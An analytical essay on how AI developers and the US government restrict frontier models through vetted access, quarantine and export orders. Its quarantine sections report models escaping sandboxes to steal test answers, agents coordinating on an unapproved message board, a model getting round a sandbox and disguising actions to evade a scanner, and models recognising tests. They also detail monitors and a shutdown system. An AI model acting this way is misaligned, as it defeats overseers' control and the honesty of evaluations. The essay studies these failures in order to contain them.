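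Many business customers disliked the rule, and OpenAI announced in August that it would offer a service without retention. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the records on the customer's own servers, and began an early rollout in November. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic's automated checks look for signs of an attack and alert both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot open the records. It therefore has to rely on the customer to investigate.

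Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The published rules set no date for members to renew. A firm that was sound when it joined could later change its owners or its line of work, and regular renewals would give Anthropic a chance to notice. Anthropic also moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without asking them to qualify again for current models.

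### OpenAI's trusted access and Google's Argon

OpenAI adopted a similar system. By June it was giving vetted security researchers and organisations a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, which they could use to find bugs, study malware and work out how attacks had been carried out. In September it limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber features in much the same way. By November it also had GPT-6 Cyber, a model that can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

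Both companies now rely heavily on login security. OpenAI requires members of its cyber programme to sign in to ChatGPT with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential stored on a physical device that an attacker cannot copy remotely. Yubico argues in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that this will disrupt criminals who create, test and resell compromised accounts. Yubico sells these devices and gains from the rule, but its reasoning is sound because a physical device is harder to sell than a password.

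For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before admitting them. It concedes that its standard safeguards can hinder useful research. Tying access to institutions gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, but it excludes capable scientists whose universities have no agreement.

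On 30 September, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing their leading models with only some capabilities closed. Closing the whole model, as Google did, offers more protection against dangers for which nobody has yet built a classifier.

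Outsiders have trouble comparing models that they cannot freely use. In Anthropic's own comparison, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a cybersecurity test and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. But the two scores come from different sets of tasks, so they do not show which model is better at attacking systems or which more urgently needs closed access.

### Admitting the wrong people and excluding the right ones

Any vetting process will wrongly admit some applicants and wrongly reject others. Stricter vetting reduces wrongful admissions but usually increases wrongful rejections. The invented figures below assume 10,000 applicants, of whom 20 are malicious.

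| | Lighter vetting | Stricter vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious applicants rejected | 90% | 99% |
| Share of legitimate applicants rejected | 5% | 20% |
| Malicious applicants admitted, on average | 2 | 0.2 |
| Legitimate applicants excluded | 499 | 1,996 |

Stricter vetting keeps out 1.8 more malicious applicants and excludes 1,497 more legitimate ones, or about 830 for each malicious applicant it stops. That is far too many if the model only helps people analyse malware, but could be well justified if it helps them attack a power grid. This is the best argument for having several levels of access, with slower checks for more dangerous uses.

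Anthropic's account of its programme gives target times for decisions but no error rates, so outsiders cannot place it on a table like this one. Wrongful refusals are also easier to count than wrongful approvals, because a defender who is turned away can complain, while an attacker who gets in will keep quiet. The security researcher Andre Boyle called the programme broken in *Anthropic's Broken Cyber Verification Program*. A single complaint is weak evidence about how often vetting goes wrong, and a developer that responded only to complaints would gradually make its vetting too lax.

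A developer could measure how often it admits the wrong people by hiring testers to apply with false identities and invented firms. If 3 of 50 such applications succeeded, the estimated error rate would be 6%, though a sample that small would leave wide uncertainty. Publishing only this rate would let outsiders judge the process without revealing which tricks worked.

Repeated applications are another weakness. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to a defender who sent the wrong document. But a malicious applicant with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 65% chance of getting in within ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The company should be able to reduce that chance by comparing each application with earlier ones, though an attacker who used a different stolen identity each time would be harder to recognise.

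The rules exclude some applicants no matter how good the vetting is. A freelance penetration tester, however skilled, can get Defense Access at most, because the higher levels accept only organisations. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, while it worked with the government to widen access. Applicants also lack access while they wait for review, and Anthropic reports that high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. Even after approval, a classifier may block work that a member's level allows.

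### Stolen accounts, insiders and resale

A developer can vet every member correctly and still lose control of an account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse of AI models involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring for unusual behaviour. Anthropic did not link these cases to Mythos.

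Limiting the number of users reduces the risk of account theft. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent. An organisation's chance of losing at least one account is then 2.5% with 25 accounts, 7.2% with 75, and about 86% with 2,000. Defense Access has no default limit on users, so Anthropic should expect thieves to get into some of its accounts and should allow members to do only what it could tolerate a thief doing.

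Stronger login security does not stop misuse by insiders, who already have valid logins. A penetration tester can use the same techniques on an unauthorised target as on an authorised one. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the model cannot check who owns the network it is attacking. Background checks and small teams reduce the risk somewhat.

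Keeping the records on the customer's servers makes misuse by insiders harder to catch. By default, the customer's staff review any alert, and in a small security firm the reviewer may be the person who caused it. Customers have good reasons to keep their data private, particularly when it describes unrepaired flaws in their systems. Anthropic could require the reviewer to work outside the team that uses the model, or send in an independent investigator after a serious alert.

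Sales through cloud providers put another company between the developer and the user. Customers can reach Mythos through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as through other companies' coding tools. Specialized Access is not available through other companies' tools. Before Anthropic enables access for a cloud account, the applicant must run a command that proves control of the account, which stops a reseller from using its own approval to get access for someone else's account. A member that serves customers without permission breaks its contract, but Anthropic can remove it only after discovering the breach.

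Monitoring depends on what the cloud provider supports. The programme normally requires people at Anthropic to review automated safety alerts, but Amazon Bedrock, one of Amazon's services for running AI models, does not yet allow this. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that already have an exemption from data retention, so it keeps no records for any member on that service. The exemption probably goes to large customers that the company knows well, but a thief who got into one of their accounts would leave less evidence behind.

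Vetting users also does not change how the model itself behaves. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5, which vetted partners had used since June, took credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios. The rate fell to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often suspected that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

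## Quarantine: keeping a model for isolated research

A quarantine limits who may use a model, what they may use it for, and what the model can access. A full quarantine has seven parts.

| Part | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated computing | Machines separate from the company's other systems | Damage to those systems |
| Named researchers | A short list of people, each with a reason to use the model | Theft or misuse by insiders |
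| Permitted purposes | Stated experiments and no ordinary work | Gradual spread into daily use |
| Limits on tools and networks | Only the software and connections that an experiment needs | Attacks on outsiders |
| Review of what leaves | A check on results, code and files before anyone uses them elsewhere | Sabotaged code, dangerous instructions, copies of the weights |
| Logs | Records that the model cannot alter | Misbehaviour that nobody notices |
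| Exit conditions | Findings that would lead to wider use, further study or deletion | A study that never ends |

OpenAI rebuilt its research environments along many of these lines in 2026, though mainly to train models it hoped to release.

Developers isolate models in three ways, which differ in how much output leaves the isolated environment. When a model is isolated for testing, only scores and logs should leave. In restricted internal research, a few staff also use the model's answers in their work. In the third, a developer can publish the model's results while keeping the model itself internal.

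### Isolation for testing

When testers remove a model's usual safeguards to measure what it can do, they rely on a sandbox to keep the test from affecting anyone else.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind in July 2026, using versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with their guardrails removed. The models escaped the sandbox, reached the internet through a software vulnerability, and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to the test, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

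METR investigated the breach and reported in August that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. If so, a quarantine has to contain models that are only trying to score well, along with any that are trying to escape.

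OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails because it trusted the sandbox, so once the sandbox failed, little else could stop them. OpenAI later wrote that preventing such incidents would require safeguards that work as fast as the agents.

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the new rules. OpenAI designed the network so that a break-in at any single point would not be enough to reach the internet. It applied the strictest rules to Astra and to models built for cybersecurity, and moved safety research to the new environments first.

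The company also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which a model used tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

These changes did not prevent the September incident, in which a model in training got past its network isolation and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had cut many of the connections between its training machines and the internet but kept some for measuring performance, storing logs and checking logins. After the incident, it had teams of AI agents attack these services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in almost every one, the agents found weaknesses that gave them limited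 internet access.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Its models now train on a large indexed store of copied web pages and in simulated online environments. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced the change.

Critics had long asked why companies did not disconnect their models. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, also quoted by InfoCom, replied that training depends on many tools and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that full separation would mean moving research teams into the data centres. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI avoids some of that burden by using stored web pages, but its researchers still connect to the machines remotely,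 so the isolation is incomplete.

In the account it published on 18 November, OpenAI described how its research environments combine sandboxes that have few permissions with virtual machines and with barriers around its networks and cloud services. It also disclosed a central shutdown system called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works:

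1. Every research job gets its own identifier. If the model will act as an agent, the job also needs an approved safety case.
2. Before the model produces output, the software that runs it asks Control Room for permission.
3. A second model monitors frontier training and can order Control Room to stop a job.
4. Control Room then refuses further requests from that job. The model stops within 35 seconds, a delay that comes from storing earlier permissions for a short time.

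If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models cannot run until it recovers. This is the right default because an attacker gains nothing by disabling the system. OpenAI also checks for models running outside Control Room.

Speed matters because agents work quickly and in large numbers. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. If each agent takes one action every ten seconds, 1,200 agents can take 432,000 actions in that hour, compared with about 4,200 in the 35 seconds a shutdown takes. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitor triggers the shutdown, so a fast shutdown doesn't help with behaviour that the monitor misses.

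OpenAI credits its monitor with catching the September incident, which is good evidence that monitoring can work when isolation fails, but does not show how many incidents the monitor missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

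### Restricted internal research

Once staff use a model for real work, its mistakes can affect code, data and decisions. The Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats internal use as a form of deployment.

They describe three features that can make internal use riskier than public use. The internal version may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions. Staff or other AI systems may have privileged access to it. The company may also apply it to its most valuable work, especially AI research, where a model secretly pursuing its own goals could influence the design of its successors.

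The law partly reflects this view. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release in most of them. California's SB 53, as quoted by Transformer, mentions deployment and extensive internal use separately but calls for a review of safeguards before either.

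In spring 2026, OpenAI let a limited group of staff use, under monitoring, a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. During this restricted use, it misbehaved in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two main examples.

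In the first, the model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal message service. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour of searching, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

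In the second, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private answers to a problem. When an automated scanner blocked it, it disguised its actions to get past the scanner. It was open about this in its comments to the user. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that judged one action at a time could miss what the steps were meant to achieve.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access,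 and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

This is a useful example of an exit condition, but the evidence behind it is fairly thin. The tasks came from failures that OpenAI already knew about, and a rerun does not always reproduce the original behaviour. Some of the severity ratings also look too low. In one "low-severity" case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because the command timed out.

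The pause also slowed OpenAI's own work, and no law had required it. An employee known online as Roon welcomed the company's willingness to take down a "well loved system" despite the slowdown. The more a company depends on a model, the less likely it is to take it down voluntarily.

By April, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview so widely that it could not rely on limited permissions to rule out any of the six main ways it thought the model might cause serious harm. A strict quarantine would have ruled out only some of them.

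| How the model might cause harm | What a strict quarantine would do |
|---|---|
| Deliberately doing poor work across safety research | Little, if safety research is the permitted purpose |
| Undermining a particular safety project | Little, for the same reason |
| Hiding weaknesses in code to help later models | Prevent it, if none of the model's code leaves |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Prevent it, if nobody trains a model on its output |
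| Copying itself out of the company | Make it much harder, if the isolation holds |
| Running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company | Make it much harder, if the isolation holds |

The first two dangers remain because researchers have to use the model's work to learn anything from it. Even without network access, a model could hide an inconvenient result or direct them towards a false lead. Researchers can reduce this risk by repeating important experiments without the model, but that is slow and loses some of the benefit of using it.

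### Publishing results without the model

Mathematics suits a developer that wants to share a model's work but not the model, because readers can check a proof without trusting its author. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge produced with Claude followed a month later.

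Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The rest do not, and OpenAI warned that these could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians still have to read them closely, which could take years for hundreds of papers.

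The Riemann proof has stronger support. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, said they had formally verified it. Formal verification establishes that a statement follows from the accepted axioms, but people must still confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short and well known, but can be hard for a new theorem with complicated definitions.

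A correct proof is not evidence that the model that produced it is safe. The long-running OpenAI model disproved a conjecture, but it also broke out of its sandbox.

Other kinds of results are harder to release safely. A drug candidate needs laboratory tests before anyone knows whether it works. Code can do what the user asked and still contain a hidden weakness. A description of a software flaw helps attackers until someone fixes the flaw. The developer has to judge whether such results could do harm as well as whether they are correct.

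It also has to make that judgement before publication. In the NanoGPT contest, the model invented an improved way of adjusting the training process. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it and cut the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a rival company, also found the submission during a test and built on it. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not have reversed a harmful one.

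Publishing results, such as the 722 manuscripts, gives the public some of the benefit of a withheld model. However, the developer still chooses which questions the model works on and which answers to publish, so mathematicians outside the company can read the manuscripts but cannot request more.

### Biosafety levels and the dispute over H5N1

For decades, laboratories have handled microbes under containment that is stricter for more dangerous ones. US guidelines set four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff can work on open benches with microbes that are not known to make healthy adults ill. Level 3 covers microbes that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, and it requires controlled entry and inward airflow. Level 4 is for the most dangerous microbes, often ones with no vaccine or treatment. Staff work in suits with their own air supply or handle the microbes inside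 sealed cabinets.

AI developers could borrow several practices from this system. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, among other hazards. They found three recurring themes: assessing and reducing risks, sharing safety information with selected people, and limiting access inside the organisation. They recommend that AI companies base staff access to advanced internal models on need, possibly with security clearance, and set up a board and a dedicated team to oversee internal use.

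Biologists have also argued over what may leave the laboratory. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Supporters said the research would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that an accident, or someone using the published methods, could start a pandemic.

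In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work that ended up lasting about a year. In March, the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

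Leaving out the details was difficult partly because nobody had a working system for giving them only to scientists who needed them. AI developers face the same problem when they publish what they learn from a dangerous model. Anthropic removed some passages from its report on Mythos Preview, partly because they could have helped people misuse AI. It made the full text available to its technical staff and planned to show it to some outside reviewers. This can work for one company's report, but the company chooses the reviewers.

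The comparison with biology fails in at least four ways:

- A virus does not look for weaknesses in its container, whereas a capable model can search its sandbox for hours. OpenAI's own agents found flaws that its engineers had missed, so a design that has kept out earlier models may not hold the next one.
- A virus can multiply in anyone it infects. Stolen weights do nothing until someone runs them on suitable hardware, but a thief can copy them perfectly while the original stays in place.
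- Biologists usually choose a containment level from what they know about a microbe. Researchers may have to quarantine a new model before they know what it can do, as OpenAI did when it tightened security around Astra on preliminary evidence. The altered H5N1 viruses raised a similar problem, but biologists at least knew a great deal about influenza.
- A laboratory has no reason to use H5N1 for its everyday business. An AI company can use its most dangerous model to write software, do research and build the next model, so it has a constant incentive to relax the rules.

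### What quarantine can justify

Research is a good reason to quarantine a dangerous model instead of deleting it. If OpenAI had deleted its long-running model after the first incidents, it would have had more trouble finding out what had gone wrong and whether its new safeguards worked. Researchers can also use a badly behaved model to test whether their monitors would catch another one like it. For these benefits, safety researchers, including some from outside the company, need access to the model.

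Quarantining a model cannot justify letting the company's staff use it for ordinary work. Anthropic said in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This applies even when the company has good security, because the model's code and advice can spread through the company without the model leaving its sandbox. Anthropic had acted on this concern before release became an issue. According to Exame, it postponed a stage of pre-training to strengthen its safety measures and temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. A company that wants its engineers to use a model every day needs the same evidence as for any other internal deployment.

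A period in quarantine is also weak evidence that a model is ready for release. Strict isolation removes the live websites, long projects and unpredictable users that the model would encounter after release. Researchers who loosen the isolation will learn more about its behaviour, but any misbehaviour may then affect people outside the research team.

The developer can manage this conflict by loosening one limit at a time. It might first let the model work on copies of real projects, then let a few staff use its output after review, and only later give it a limited connection to the company's live systems. Before each step, the developer should decide what behaviour would send the model back to the previous one. The safeguards also have to be ready by then, since OpenAI's experience suggests a persistent model may find a weak point within an hour.

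The developer should also set a date for reviewing the quarantine. Researchers may learn all they can from a model within a few months, but someone could steal it for as long as the weights exist. If the study has ended and nobody can make the model safe enough to use, deleting it removes the risk of theft. Keeping it would need a stronger reason than that it might become useful, particularly if the company has a newer model with the same faults.

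## Government denial: orders that block or suspend deployment

A developer can reverse its own decision to refuse release, close access or quarantine a model. If a public authority forbids deployment, the developer has to satisfy the authority or win in court, and customers who built products on the model have even less say. In June 2026 the US government denied deployment of a leading model, the first time it is known to have done so, ten days after announcing a voluntary procedure for reviewing such models.

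### The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, instructs federal agencies and places no duty on developers. It gave the agencies 60 days to design a review with three parts:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides by comparing the model's skill at cyberattack with a classified threshold.
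2. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, who receive the model early.

The 30-day period comes before the trusted partners get the model, so general release could be much later. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that the administration had considered 90 days but shortened the period to address industry's concerns.

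The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that disagreed with the NSA director could not appeal under it. The lack of an appeal matters because developers who declined to take part could face consequences. The order left the agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

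Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). That threat makes the review largely mandatory in practice, although it is formally voluntary.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restriction was to last "until further notice". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick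 explained how to apply for a licence but gave no basis for the restriction.

This was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never sent one this broad. The order applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, though the export rules do not count lawful residents as foreign persons.

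The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic and a partner in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. At the hearing, Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House, as the *Wall Street Journal* had reported. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call.

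The administration and Anthropic gave different impressions of how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a pause without supplying the evidence.

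### Why Anthropic closed both models to everyone

The order let US citizens inside the country use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could usually estimate which country a user was in, so it might have blocked most use from abroad. That would not have been enough, because the order also barred foreign visitors to the United States from using Fable.

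Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes a further difficulty with business customers, many of whom had built Fable into programming tools, sales platforms and automated agents that sent it requests without anyone logging in to Claude. Even a customer with only American staff on its contract might have had a foreign contractor whose work reached the model through one of these tools. Anthropic could not have identified that contractor without the customer's help.

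Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 million users of a service inside the United States are foreign nationals and a new identity check wrongly passes 1% of them. 50,000 people would then have forbidden access, and each could expose the company to a penalty. A company with months to prepare might negotiate an acceptable error rate with the government, but Anthropic had to comply at once, so it shut off both models worldwide that evening and left its other models running.

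### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and its co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that US officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns (Fortune, 2026). The letter had not specified those concerns, so this condition gave Anthropic almost no indication of what it had to fix.

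On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. More than 100 US organisations and government agencies regained access that day. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and kept the right to change the terms again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

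Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That makes sense for enforcement, because Anthropic already knew who used Mythos. The government could approve a list of organisations, which did not exist for Fable, instead of asking the company to establish every user's nationality.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8, the older model that answered the blocked requests, could find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier therefore probably did little to keep attackers from finding them.

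Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). He was using the word politically, whereas it normally describes a model's behaviour. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier, the promises or some other assurance ended the ban. An authority that has not stated its conditions can bargain for things that have little to do with the original danger.

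### The dispute over the facts

Security experts criticized the order within days. On 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift it and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry believed the order had a factual basis. The Associated Press reported his comments in the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

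Anthropic's tests support him. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model the company tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could repeat the comparison with public models.

The government's case is mainly about acting under uncertainty. On 12 June, officials knew that someone had bypassed the safeguards of a model with exceptional skill at cyberattack, but they may not have known how much further the technique could go. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls stopping access quickly and settling the technical merits afterwards the conservative choice, and finds this case persuasive. Kessler told Congress that the government assesses frontier models itself through the Center for AI Standards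 and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce.

That argument could justify a stop of a few days, but it weakens with time. Testing whether other models could reproduce a handful of findings is quick, and a negative answer would have removed much of the urgency. A jailbreak of Fable also doesn't explain the ban on Mythos, whose vetted users already had the abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block. The government may have worried separately about foreign access to Mythos, but it did not say so in its letter.

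Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce might still have wanted more protection around such a capable model, since even strong safeguards can fail. But it published no evidence, so the critics have the stronger argument about this jailbreak on the public record. Classified evidence could change that, but nobody outside the government can assess it.

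DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, observes that Anthropic and the government both controlled access to the model's cyber capability even though Anthropic had reported low levels of misaligned behaviour.

### Whether the law allowed it

The letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military's intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes several novel steps in applying these powers to Fable and Mythos, each open to challenge.

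| Legal question | In favour of the order | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Is an AI model a controlled technology? | The law covers information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items | The letter named no such items, and earlier proposals covered weights rather than models |
| Is answering a prompt an export? | Users can train a copy of a model on its answers | Users never receive the weights or source code |
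| Can a rule about military intelligence cover everyone? | Foreign militaries could use the models' skill at cyberattack | The rule concerns listed countries such as China and Russia |
| Did Commerce follow the right procedure? | Kessler said "is informed" letters need no review by other departments | Members of Congress pointed to a statutory requirement for interagency review and public notice |

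The most important question is whether remote use counts as an export, because Fable's users only exchanged messages with a model on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

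Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues, by comparison with ordinary software, that the possibility of copying a model through its answers should not make access to the model an export. Giving a foreigner inside the United States object code, the form of a program that computers run, does not count as an export, even though an expert can sometimes use it to reconstruct something like the human-readable source code. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, since training on a model's answers may be easier than reconstructing source code.

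Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He suggested that an individual answer, such as working exploit code, might itself be controlled technology. This avoids the remote-access problem because the user receives the answer. But it fits the June order poorly because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

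Anthropic complied without going to court, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. Its suit, filed on 23 June, argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. This leaves plaintiffs like Legion with narrower arguments, mainly that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

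Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of the reason for an emergency ruling. A court challenge is therefore a weak remedy for a short ban, because a developer can lose weeks of business before a judge considers the case, and the government can end the order before a judge rules against it.

### GPT-5.6: a restriction without an order

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned. It had planned a wider launch, but at the administration's request it limited GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model, to about 20 customers the administration had approved. Sam Altman had discussed the launch with Lutnick two days earlier.

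OpenAI cooperated but said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it kept useful tools from developers, security professionals and foreign partners. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, Altman wrote on X that extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It still acknowledged unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools.

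Altman is right to distinguish testing a model from choosing its customers. Testing teaches officials something about the model's dangers, but if they choose the customers, they can also favour some firms over their competitors without explaining why. Someone has to choose the members of a closed access class, and leaving the choice to the developer has its own problems. Published criteria would reduce the danger in either case, but the administration had none for GPT-5.6.

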